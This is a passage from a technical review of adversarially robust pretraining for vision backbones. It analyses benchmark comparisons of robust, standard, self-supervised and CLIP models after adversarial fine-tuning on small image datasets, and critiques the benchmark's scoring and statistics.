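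Poor tuning is another possible reason for the failure. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed-budget runs in searches limited to 30 minutes, using a method that stops weak candidates early. When a network shows no progress for its first 10 to 30 epochs, good and bad settings look the same, so stopping early can easily discard the good ones. The scheduled runs reused the chosen settings, which makes their advantage over the fixed-budget runs more convincing because the settings were not tuned for them. It is still unclear how much of the original failure better settings or longer training would have prevented.

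## Does the advantage last when fine-tuning is long and well tuned?

In the broadest comparison so far, robust pretraining loses much of its advantage when fine-tuning is long. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* adversarially fine-tuned 40 backbones and tuned the settings for each separately. After 50 epochs, the best standard backbones pretrained on more images than ImageNet-1k contains had overtaken the robust backbones. Standard backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k were about level with the robust ones. Robust backbones still ranked highest when fine-tuning was short or the backbone stayed frozen.

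### Forty backbones and six small datasets

The 40 backbones have 5 million to 90 million parameters. Twenty-six had standard pretraining, five had robust pretraining, and nine used self-supervision for some or all of their pretraining. Each went through three kinds of adversarial fine-tuning: 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, 5 epochs of full fine-tuning, and 50 epochs of linear probing. Each kind used both classic adversarial training and TRADES, on six datasets, which makes 1,440 fine-tuned models. The training attack was always ten-step APGD at 4/255.

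| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Batches per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 1,020 | 1.0 |
| UC Merced Land Use (satellite images) | 21 | 1,428 | 1.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 3,128 | 3.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 3,334 | 3.2 |
| Caltech101 | 101 | 5,899 | 5.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 6,922 | 6.6 |

The last column shows the number of weight updates per epoch, which is the number of training images divided by the batch size of 1,042. A network gets about 50 updates on Flowers and 330 on Cars in 50 epochs, but only about 5 and 33 in five epochs. Even the long protocol therefore involves few updates.

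Each fine-tuned model was tested on clean images, on attacks in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and on common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. The attack radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ (the same as in training), 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1.

### How the benchmark scores a model

Six datasets and five conditions give 30 accuracy figures for every combination of backbone and loss. The benchmark reduces them to one number in two ways. The Borda score comes from voting theory and uses only ranks:

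$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\big(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\big)$$

Here v is a pairing of a dataset with a test condition, rank_v(i) is the rank of combination i among the 80 that share a fine-tuning protocol, and m_v is the last rank, which is 80 if there are no ties. A combination therefore gets one point for each combination it ranks above, and one that ranked first in all 30 pairings would score 79 × 30 = 2,370.

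The sum score adds the accuracies themselves:

$$S(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}a_v(i)$$

Each accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible sum is 30. Dividing a sum by 30 gives the average accuracy.

Both scores combine adversarial robustness with accuracy on clean and corrupted images, which accounts for 12 of the 30 figures. Suppose that on every dataset, one model has 90% accuracy on clean images, 80% on corrupted images and 20% under each of the three attacks, while another has 70%, 60% and 33.3%. Both have a sum of 13.8, although the second is about 13 points more accurate under attack. A model with no adversarial robustness could in principle reach 12 by classifying every clean and corrupted image correctly.

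### Larger datasets take the top places

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the top-ranked model is a ConvNeXt-B with standard ImageNet-22k pretraining, fine-tuned with TRADES. It has a Borda score of 2,281, and its accuracies sum to 19.79, an average of 66%. Its average accuracy under attack must be at least 43%, because the sum would require that much even if its accuracy on clean and corrupted images were perfect. The best robust backbone, also a ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned with TRADES, ranks ninth with a sum of 16.63, an average of 55%.

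The eight combinations that rank above the robust ConvNeXt-B all use backbones pretrained on more than ImageNet-1k. Five had standard pretraining on ImageNet-22k or its subset ImageNet-12k, and three were self-supervised. Among backbones pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, the robust ConvNeXt-B ranks first, but it is barely ahead of the standard ConvNeXt-B, which is second with a sum of 16.42.

Robust backbones take the first three places in both of the other protocols, but their lead in the sums is smaller than those rankings suggest.

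| Fine-tuning | Highest sum, robust backbone | Highest sum, standard backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 epochs | ConvNeXt-B, 16.63 | ConvNeXt-B (22k), 19.79 |
| Full, 5 epochs | ConvNeXt-T, 7.73 | Swin-B (22k, then 1k), 7.27 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | DeiT-S, 9.13 | Swin-B (22k, then 1k), 8.00 |

Even the best models under a constrained protocol are weak. The best 5-epoch sum corresponds to an average accuracy of 26%. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes the best 50-epoch sum as 61% higher than this, but it is 156% higher. The 5-epoch sum is 61% lower than the 50-epoch sum. A developer with enough compute for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning has little reason to choose either constrained protocol for the final model.

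### The same images, with and without attacks

The overall ranking mixes the effects of pretraining method and amount of data, since every robust backbone was pretrained only on ImageNet-1k while many of the others were pretrained on far more. A fairer test pairs each robust backbone with a standard one of the same architecture that was also pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. The benchmark includes five such pairs. The following comparison is calculated from its published ranking table, which does not group the results this way, and shows sums after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

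| Architecture | Robust, TRADES | Standard, TRADES | Robust, classic | Standard, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.63 | 16.42 | 13.77 | 14.39 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 14.71 | 15.60 | 10.63 | 14.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.83 | 8.87 | 11.79 | 7.89 |
| DeiT-S | 13.21 | 6.86 | 11.17 | 8.40 |
| ViT-B | 9.28 | 12.50 | 7.74 | 11.31 |

The robust backbone leads in five of the ten comparisons and has the higher Borda score in the same five. Its sum is 0.23 higher on average across all ten, which is less than one percentage point of accuracy, but individual differences are large in both directions. Robust pretraining raised the average accuracy of DeiT-S with TRADES by 21 points and lowered that of ViT-B by about 11.

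The backbones in each pair share an architecture and training images but differ in other ways. Four of the robust backbones come from Singh and colleagues, who start with a finished standard model and then train it adversarially, so these backbones had more total training than their standard counterparts. Singh and colleagues also released versions with a ConvStem, a few convolutional layers that replace the single step in which a network cuts the image into patches. On ImageNet, the ConvStem raised the robust accuracy of a small vision transformer from 44.0% to 48.1%. The benchmark lists its robust backbones only by architecture name, so some pairs may also differ in their first layers.

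The ResNet-50 pair is unbalanced in a different way. Its robust weights come from a 2019 software library, while its standard weights come from a 2021 recipe designed to modernise ResNet training. The robust backbone still did better with both losses.

The ViT-B result is the most unexpected. The robust ViT-B scored far below the robust DeiT-S, a smaller network with the same design, although Singh and colleagues' larger transformers are about six points more robust on ImageNet than their small ones. Hua and colleagues also got the opposite result when they fully fine-tuned a different robust ViT-B, which beat its standard counterpart by 11 points on Caltech256. Poorly chosen settings for this one backbone would explain both discrepancies, but there is no direct evidence of that. Without the ViT-B pair, robust pretraining leads in five of eight comparisons.

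### More ImageNet data does not always help

If the larger datasets explain why standard backbones lead, then more data should also help when the architecture stays fixed. Four architectures in the benchmark have standard versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k, on ImageNet-22k, and on ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k. Their sums after 50 epochs, with TRADES and then classic adversarial training, were:

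| Architecture | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-22k | 22k, then 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.42 / 14.39 | 19.79 / 15.99 | 17.02 / 15.13 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 15.60 / 14.19 | 15.07 / 13.12 | 16.49 / 8.97 |
| ViT-B | 12.50 / 11.31 | 9.20 / 8.74 | 7.77 / 7.51 |
| ViT-S | 9.14 / 2.74 | 8.26 / 6.48 | 8.69 / 6.10 |

The version with more data wins only seven of the 16 comparisons. It always wins for ConvNeXt-B and never for ViT-B. The data explanation therefore fits the top of the ranking but not the benchmark as a whole. At the top, ConvNeXt-B clearly beats its robust counterpart when pretrained with ImageNet-22k, but only narrowly or not at all when pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Some of the irregular scores may again come from poor settings. When the loss changed from classic adversarial training to TRADES, the sum nearly doubled for ConvNeXt-T pretrained on both datasets and more than tripled for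 ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

### Why the short protocols favour robust backbones

A robust backbone already has features that resist attack, so it needs less change to become a robust classifier. A standard backbone has little chance to develop such features in only 5 to 33 weight updates, or when it is frozen. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls robust pretraining the clear winner when resources are limited. For linear probing, this finding agrees with the margin argument and with the results of Hua and colleagues.

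The ranking overstates the case, however. In the five matched pairs, the number of comparisons out of ten in which the robust backbone leads depends on the score:

| Fine-tuning | By Borda score | By sum |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 50 epochs | 5 | 5 |
| Full, 5 epochs | 8 | 4 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 8 | 6 |

A useless classifier can gain points in the Borda score when most models do badly. If a classifier gives the same answer for every image, no attack can change its answer. On a dataset with 100 equally common classes, it is right 1% of the time with or without an attack. In the 18 of 30 rankings that are for accuracy under attack, that would place it above an otherwise accurate model whose accuracy falls to zero.

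This seems to have happened in the linear-probing results. If the classes were equally common, a constant classifier would have a sum of about 0.55. An EfficientNet-B0 fine-tuned with TRADES has a sum of 0.54 and still ranks tenth, just above a Swin-B with a sum of 8.00. A similar effect could raise the rank of a robust backbone that had learned little of the new task. By sum, the robust DeiT-S, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 still beat their standard counterparts under linear probing with both losses, but the robust ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B don't.

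*A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that linear-probing scores are better than a 5-epoch trial at predicting which combinations will do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, especially with TRADES. A developer could use linear probing to screen many backbones before full fine-tuning. But linear probing favours robust backbones more than long fine-tuning does, so a screen should keep some standard backbones even if they score lower.

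### How well tuned were the models?

An automatic search, limited to 140 minutes on one graphics processor, chose the settings for each combination of backbone, loss, protocol and dataset. In full fine-tuning, these settings included separate learning rates and weight decays for the backbone and the final layer, and whether to lower the learning rates along a cosine curve. Earlier benchmarks of adversarial training had used the same settings for every model.

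Every network got the same tuning time, but the largest have almost 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the search could try fewer settings for them. Compute was held equal because developers face the same constraint. Two backbones with the same architecture run at about the same speed, so this choice should not bias the matched pairs much, but it can distort comparisons between sizes. The search also scored each setting on a quarter of the validation images. For Land Use, that is 63 images spread over 21 classes, which makes the selection noisy.

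Tuning time may matter a great deal for standard backbones. In the fixed-budget runs of Ngnawé and colleagues, whose searches lasted only 30 minutes, a standard ConvNeXt-B was far less robust than a robust one on Aircraft and Cars at 4/255. In the benchmark, which includes both datasets, the same type of standard backbone, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k, has a higher overall score than the robust one (15.13 to 13.77) with the same loss, classic adversarial training. Longer tuning could explain the reversal, which would mean that some of the failures that a gradual budget fixes were due to poor tuning. But the studies also used different robust weights and batch sizes, and the benchmark's overall score includes more than ℓ∞ accuracy, so the comparison can't show that tuning time is the cause.

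Robust backbones may also have more to gain from a better recipe. Robust Linear Initialization trains the final layer before the rest of the network, which the benchmark did not do. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* found that this step raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning on Stanford Dogs by 23.6 points on average at 4/255 and 11.7 points at 8/255. Gains of that size on one dataset could change the order of several matched pairs, although dog breeds suit an ImageNet backbone unusually well.

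The benchmark's adversarial accuracies may also be too high. Its description of the test sets suggests that each image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, in rotation, instead of all four, so some images would have faced only a weaker attack. Croce and Hein measured one ImageNet model's accuracy at 27.6% under all four attacks and 46.8% under Square Attack alone. If each of the other three attacks had left it at about 28%, rotation would give about 33%. The best models exceeded 80% accuracy in all five conditions on Caltech101 and Land Use, but those results need confirmation with the attacks combined.

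Rotation should affect robust and standard backbones in similar ways, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute figures than for the ranking. A more basic limit is the small sample of five robust backbones, four of them from the same research group. The ranking also gives one score per combination without a margin of error, and the 0.2 difference between the two ConvNeXt-B backbones could easily be due to chance. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop, and no independent group has yet repeated the full comparison.

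### Do larger robust backbones pay off?

Robust pretraining takes more compute as the network grows, so its cost is easier to justify if larger robust backbones do much better downstream. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* measured the gain from medium networks (25 to 30 million parameters) to large ones (80 to 90 million) as the difference between their average scores, divided by the mean of the two:

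$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{large}-\text{medium}}{(\text{large}+\text{medium})/2}$$

After 50 epochs, the gain was 12% for robust backbones and 43% for standard ones pretrained on a single dataset. The paper suggests that medium robust backbones already do well and so have less room for improvement.

The published Borda scores reproduce both figures. The large group contains only two robust backbones, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. In ConvNeXt, the only convolutional family with robust versions in both sizes, the robust score rose by 32% on the same measure from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, compared with 13% for the standard versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k. From DeiT-S to ViT-B, the robust score fell by 25%. The small average gain of 12% therefore depends on the puzzling result for ViT-B.

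Singh and colleagues also found that larger models were more robust after fine-tuning. They adversarially fine-tuned ConvNeXt backbones that were robust at 8/255 on other datasets, also at 8/255. Moving from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B raised robust accuracy from 50.9% to 54.8% on Flowers-102, from 32.3% to 34.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 56.0% to 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

### Does it help to switch losses?

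All five robust backbones came from classic adversarial training, so fine-tuning them with TRADES means switching losses. The average scores with and without a switch did not differ significantly. However, the best result from a robust backbone came with a switch on five of the six datasets. The authors report a probability of 0.041 that chance would produce such a result, and conclude that switching can help when fine-tuning is long.

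The binomial test's p-value of 0.041 overstates the evidence because it is based on a 40% chance of a switch. Every robust backbone ran with both losses, so the expected rate is 50%, and the probability of at least five switches in six is 7/64, or about 0.11.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of switching losses from the effect of TRADES itself. TRADES gave a higher sum than classic adversarial training for four of the five robust backbones, but it did the same for 22 of the 26 standard ones, which had no adversarial loss to switch from. A proper test would need robust backbones pretrained with TRADES, which should do better with classic adversarial training if switching is what helps.

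### Can TRADES prevent late learning?

TRADES includes a loss term for clean images, so it might avoid the delayed learning that standard backbones show under classic adversarial training at a fixed budget. This is an inference from the mathematics and the benchmark scores, and no one has tested it directly.

The one-feature model used earlier to explain the delay shows why it is plausible. There, with an attack of size ε = 1.2, classic adversarial training drives the feature's weight w back to zero. For small w, the TRADES loss is approximately

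$$L(w)\approx\log 2-\frac{w}{2}+\frac{w^2}{8}+\beta\,\frac{\varepsilon^2w^2}{8}$$

The last term penalizes predictions that change under attack. It depends on the square of w, so its slope is zero at w = 0, where the model gives both classes equal probability for every input and an attack can't change its predictions. The slope of the full loss there is therefore −0.5 for any attack budget, the same as in ordinary training, so the model starts to learn immediately.

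The penalty later slows the growth of w. With β = 1, the value in the benchmark, and ε = 1.2, the exact loss is lowest at w ≈ 0.94. The model then classifies every clean input correctly and every attacked one wrongly. In this example, TRADES removes the delay but adds no robustness, because the attacker can reverse the only feature. A real network can still find better features once it has started to learn.

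The benchmark only weakly supports the idea that TRADES helps mainly by preventing late learning. Some standard backbones did improve greatly with TRADES, such as CoaT-T, a small network that combines convolution and attention, which went from a sum of 6.04 to 15.83. But if the idea were right, TRADES should help standard backbones more than robust ones, which suffer less from a strong attack at the start. In the five matched pairs, it raised the sum by an average of 0.8 for the standard backbones and 1.7 for the robust ones. Xu and colleagues also got poor results from a standard ResNet-18 with a TRADES-style loss, although they used a budget of 8/255.

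Part of the advantage of TRADES may come from the scoring. Higher clean accuracy raises the benchmark score, and TRADES puts more weight on clean accuracy with β = 1 than with the larger values that Zhang and colleagues tried. Measuring clean validation accuracy at each epoch under both losses would show whether TRADES shortens the delay.

### Adversarial pretraining on more images

The benchmark doesn't show how well a robust backbone would do if it were pretrained on as many images as the best standard backbones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended adversarial training from ImageNet-1k to datasets with more than a billion images. Its method, AdvXL, saves compute by doing most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less, with only one or two attack steps. It then trains for a much shorter phase on full-size images with three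 steps. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so a frozen text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the network learns to match the perturbed image to that vector.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-1k, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 4/255. "Images seen" includes repeated views of the same image in the first phase.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1k | Images seen | Clean | Robust |
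|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

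More varied data raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points between the first two rows, which have the same network, number of images seen and attack steps. Training three times as long on the larger dataset added another 2.2 points. The later gains combine more data with longer training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Singh and colleagues gained nothing by starting from a network with standard pretraining on ImageNet-21k. It may therefore matter that the network sees the extra images during adversarial training, although the two studies used different networks and recipes.

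The larger ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L on ImageNet-1k, but 2.2 points more robust with ImageNet-21k and the longer schedule. Large robust backbones may need more than ImageNet-1k to benefit from their size, and this could also limit the large backbones in the benchmark. The better architecture also changed with scale. In a test by Wang and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B was more robust than ViT-B on ImageNet-1k (54.2% to 52.5%), while ViT-L was more robust than ConvNeXt-L after training on LAION-400M (62.2% to 58.5%). The success of convolutional networks in the benchmark may therefore not extend to much larger models. The biggest AdvXL network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier model.

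Wang and colleagues tested these networks only on ImageNet-1k, which was also part of the training data, so the results don't show how well the networks transfer to small datasets. A model that is more robust on ImageNet is not always more robust after fine-tuning on another dataset. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, their ConvNeXt-T was 4.6 points more robust on ImageNet at 8/255 than XCiT-S, a transformer from an earlier study. After adversarial fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-T was 3.0 points more robust on Flowers-102, but the two models were level on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

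The most useful experiment would be to adversarially pretrain the same ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-1k and on ImageNet-22k, then fine-tune both on the benchmark's six datasets. This can't be done with the available weights, because the code repository for AdvXL, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), offers only ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 networks, which are several times larger than any network in the benchmark.

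A later project applied adversarial training to image-text pretraining from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP on perturbed images from DataComp-1B. They tested it by zero-shot classification, in which the model matches an image to written class names without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, ΔCLIP reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 74.9% and 42.5% for an ordinary CLIP model that another group had adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, *Double Visual Defense* reports robust accuracy about 70 points higher than that of earlier robust CLIP models. ΔCLIP is also a larger network with higher-resolution input and different captions, so adversarial pretraining may account for only part of these gains.

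In one experiment from the same project, adversarial fine-tuning worked only from a robust start. The researchers attached CLIP image encoders to a language model so that it could answer questions about pictures, then trained the system on perturbed images. Training collapsed with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but with ΔCLIP it produced a more robust system. The researchers give no further details of the collapse, and increasing the perturbation budget gradually might have prevented it.

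The kind of data may matter as well as the amount. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary CLIP model by matching perturbed web images to their captions. At 1/255, the resulting model averaged 35.6% zero-shot robust accuracy across datasets and attacks, higher than models fine-tuned on a slightly larger set of images with class labels. Captions describe far more than a fixed list of classes, which could help a robust model handle unfamiliar categories. The experiment used a small budget and no further training on the test datasets, so it is weak evidence about a backbone that a developer then fine-tunes for 50 epochs.

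## Can self-supervised pretraining take its place?

Self-supervised backbones are an obvious candidate to replace robust ones, because many are available to download and training more requires no labels. Without adversarial training at any stage, they are about as easy to fool as standard backbones. With adversarial fine-tuning, the best image-text backbones match or beat robust ImageNet backbones on some tasks, but transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k without labels do worse than one with standard pretraining. Researchers can also train backbones adversarially without labels, but the large fine-tuning comparisons don't include these backbones.

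### Before any adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares seven self-supervised ResNet-50 backbones with a standard one. All eight were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, but only the standard one used the labels.

The seven methods train a network to give related outputs for different views of the same image, such as two crops. They differ mainly in how they stop the network from giving every image the same output. SimCLR and MoCo v3 push the outputs of different images apart. BYOL and DINO train the network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. SwAV sorts images into clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg keep the features from duplicating one another.

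Çağatan and colleagues ran 34 attacks on each network. Eighteen compute a separate perturbation for each image, and sixteen apply a single "universal" perturbation to all images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column covers transfer to smaller datasets, including Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and CIFAR, using a new linear layer on a frozen backbone.

| Backbone | ImageNet, clean | Mean, per-image attacks | Mean, universal attacks | PGD, 40 steps, larger budget | Linear probing, clean / mean under attack |
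|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 0.8 | 80.5 / 40.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 80.3 / 37.8 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 1.2 | 79.9 / 37.7 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 0.5 | 78.7 / 36.6 |
| Standard | 76.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 0.3 | 74.6 / 31.2 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 0.1 | 79.2 / 32.4 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 80.7 / 35.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 0.2 | 73.1 / 33.0 |

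Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised backbones are generally more robust than the standard one on ImageNet, but only four of the seven had higher accuracy than the standard one under per-image attacks. The conclusion depends partly on their main measure, the percentage of clean accuracy that a model loses. Over all 34 attacks, SimCLR averaged 32.1% accuracy and the standard network 34.5%. SimCLR still counts as slightly more robust because it started with lower clean accuracy and lost 53% of it, while the standard network lost 55%.

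Weak attacks also dominate the averages. Every network kept at least 66% accuracy under an attack that changes a single pixel, but none stayed above 1.2% under forty steps of PGD, at a budget that is presumably 1/255 (the list of settings gives no unit). One optimisation-based attack reduced all eight networks to zero accuracy. None of them would be usable under attack at 4/255 or 8/255, the budgets that robust backbones have to withstand.

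With frozen backbones, the networks that lost the most accuracy under attack on ImageNet also tended to lose the most on downstream tasks (rank correlation 0.93), and the standard backbone had the lowest average accuracy under attack. Individual datasets could differ sharply from this pattern. Under a single-step attack on CIFAR-10, the standard backbone was the most robust of the eight, at 42.8%, and SwAV the least, at 19.4%.

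Full fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-10 images reversed this order. SwAV did best, with 79.9%, and the standard network did worst, with 62.3%. Across the downstream datasets, the rank correlation with ImageNet fell to 0.12 for per-image attacks but stayed at 0.88 for universal ones. Çağatan and colleagues infer that vulnerability to universal perturbations is more deeply rooted in the backbone. Zhang, Sang and colleagues similarly found that universal patterns built against an ImageNet backbone also fooled networks fine-tuned from it. The low correlation for per-image attacks is weaker evidence, because with only eight networks a value of 0.12 is compatible with a fairly strong underlying relationship.

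To find where the vulnerability arises, Çağatan and colleagues measured how far the single-step attack turns the logits compared with how far it turns the features:

$$D=\frac{\text{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)}{\text{mean}\,\big(1-\cos(f,f')\big)}$$

Here ℓ and f are the logits and features of a clean image, and ℓ′ and f′ are those of its perturbed version. A value above 1 means that the final layer amplifies the change in direction. For frozen backbones on CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. A regression on this ratio and a similar one for size explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss among frozen backbones, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. With eight networks, two unrelated random variables would explain 29% on average, so only the higher values are informative.

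The architecture can change how robust a given method is. DINO averaged 45.2% accuracy over all the attacks with a ViT-B, compared with 34.2% with a ResNet-50. MoCo v3 was less robust with the ViT-B, losing 51% of its accuracy compared with 46% with a ResNet-50, although the ViT-B has about four times as many parameters.

None of these networks was pretrained with masked image modelling. Çağatan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the fragile features supervised classifiers rely on are less useful for contrastive, masked and diffusion models. Networks pretrained with masking may therefore depend on different fragile features, but that doesn't show whether they are harder to fool.

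### One transformer with six kinds of pretraining

Adversarial fine-tuning is a more useful test because developers who care about robustness would normally use it. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes several versions of ViT-B, so they can be compared on the same architecture. The scores below are sums of 30 accuracies, covering clean, corrupted and attacked images, so a difference of 1 is about 3.3 percentage points of average accuracy.

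| Pretraining of ViT-B | Images | Full, 50 epochs, TRADES | Full, 50 epochs, classic | Linear probing, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, then ImageNet labels | LAION-2B, then ImageNet-1k | 15.24 | 5.82 | 6.94 |
| CLIP | LAION-2B | 12.83 | 8.55 | 6.61 |
| Standard | ImageNet-1k | 12.50 | 11.31 | 4.34 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1k | 10.92 | 10.65 | 0.87 |
| Robust | ImageNet-1k | 9.28 | 7.74 | 1.74 |
| DINO | ImageNet-1k | 5.33 | 6.64 | 0.56 |

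Standard pretraining, MAE and DINO are the cleanest comparison because all three used the same images without adversarial perturbations. Labels helped with both losses. The standard backbone's average accuracy was about five points higher than MAE's with TRADES and two points higher with classic adversarial training. Its lead over DINO was 24 and 16 points, respectively.

DINO's poor result is surprising because the DINO ViT-B tested by Çağatan and colleagues resisted their attacks better than any of the ResNet-50s. A backbone's accuracy under mostly weak attacks is apparently a poor predictor of how well it will respond to adversarial fine-tuning. Bad settings could also explain the result, since the benchmark includes only one DINO backbone.

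MAE did almost as well as the standard backbone under full fine-tuning but failed when frozen. Its linear-probing score of 0.87 was barely above the 0.55 or so of a constant classifier. Learning to fill in missing pixels does not require features that a linear layer can separate by class, but full fine-tuning can change the features.

Both MAE and plain CLIP beat the robust ViT-B with both losses, but this is weak evidence about robust pretraining in general because that ViT-B's scores were suspiciously low in the matched comparison with standard pretraining. The robust DeiT-S, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 13.21 with TRADES and 11.17 with classic adversarial training. It beat MAE and CLIP with both losses, so replacing the questionable ViT-B checkpoint would change the answer.

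The least stable result is in the top row, where CLIP followed by supervised training on ImageNet had the best score of any ViT-B with TRADES and the worst with classic adversarial training. The loss alone can't easily explain a difference of over 30 points in average accuracy, and the benchmark has only one run of each combination. Adding supervised training after image-text pretraining doesn't reliably improve the score. Compared with CLIP alone, it lowered the ViT-B score with classic adversarial training and the ConvNeXt-B score with both losses, by 4.8 points with TRADES and 5.7 with classic training.

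### CLIP ConvNeXt and EVA-02

The strongest case for self-supervision comes from two other backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. One is a ConvNeXt-B pretrained with CLIP on LAION-2B, which had the second-highest sum of all 80 combinations after 50 epochs. The other is EVA-02-B, a transformer with masked pretraining on ImageNet-22k.

| Backbone | Pretraining images | TRADES | Classic |
|---|---|---|---|
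| ConvNeXt-B, standard | ImageNet-22k | 19.79 | 15.99 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | LAION-2B | 19.40 | 15.42 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | LAION-Aesthetics | 18.24 | 14.51 |
| EVA-02-B, masked | ImageNet-22k | 17.60 | 13.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | ImageNet-1k | 16.63 | 13.77 |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard | ImageNet-1k | 16.42 | 14.39 |

The CLIP backbone trained on LAION-2B beat the robust one by about nine points of average accuracy with TRADES and by five to six with classic adversarial training. The version trained on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for visual appeal, also beat it with both losses. These leads are meaningful because the robust backbone itself did well in the benchmark.

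These results don't show that captions are better than adversarial perturbations, because the datasets differ enormously in size. LAION-2B has more than 1,500 times as many images as ImageNet-1k. The CLIP checkpoint also saw 13 billion samples during training, counting repeats, according to its name, while 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k amount to fewer than 400 million. Ordinary supervised pretraining on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-22k did slightly better than CLIP with both losses. For this architecture, captions from the web were a good alternative to a large labelled dataset but had no clear advantage over one.

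EVA-02 scored higher than the robust ConvNeXt-B with TRADES but lower with classic adversarial training. It scored far above MAE, although both use masking. Compared with MAE, EVA-02 was pretrained on over ten times as many images, has a newer architecture, and was trained to predict features from an image-text model instead of pixels. The benchmark can't separate the effects of these differences, so EVA-02's success is not evidence that masking itself helps.

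EVA-02 also had the second-highest sum in linear probing, 8.11, behind the robust DeiT-S at 9.13. This probably isn't a counterexample to the rule that a frozen backbone must already be robust, because a model with 68% accuracy on clean and corrupted images and zero under every attack would get the same sum. By Borda score, which gives more weight to how models rank under attack, the frozen EVA-02 came only 14th with the same loss.

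*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also overstates how much its single-modality self-supervised backbones, which include MAE, DINO and EVA-02, gain from larger networks. It reports a gain of 80% from medium to large networks, more than for any other group. The published ranking counts DINO's ViT-B as medium, although a list elsewhere in the paper puts it with the large networks. Moving it to the large group reduces the gain to about 43%, the same as for standard backbones pretrained on one dataset.

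### Why studies disagree about CLIP

Hua and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about CLIP. They adversarially fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 and found it no more robust than a standard ImageNet-1k backbone, and far less robust than a robustly pretrained one. They recommend a smaller robust backbone over a larger non-robust one.

In experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the fine-tuning recipe. The table gives clean and robust accuracy at 4/255 for three ConvNeXt-B backbones, each fine-tuned with fixed and scheduled budgets.

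| Dataset | CLIP, fixed budget | CLIP, scheduled | Standard, scheduled | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 3.1 / 2.5 | 81.7 / 50.7 | 78.4 / 38.0 | 78.3 / 62.0 | 80.2 / 49.7 |
| Caltech256 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 87.9 / 66.9 |
| Cars | 2.8 / 1.6 | 90.9 / 74.1 | 88.9 / 57.7 | 86.1 / 68.4 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

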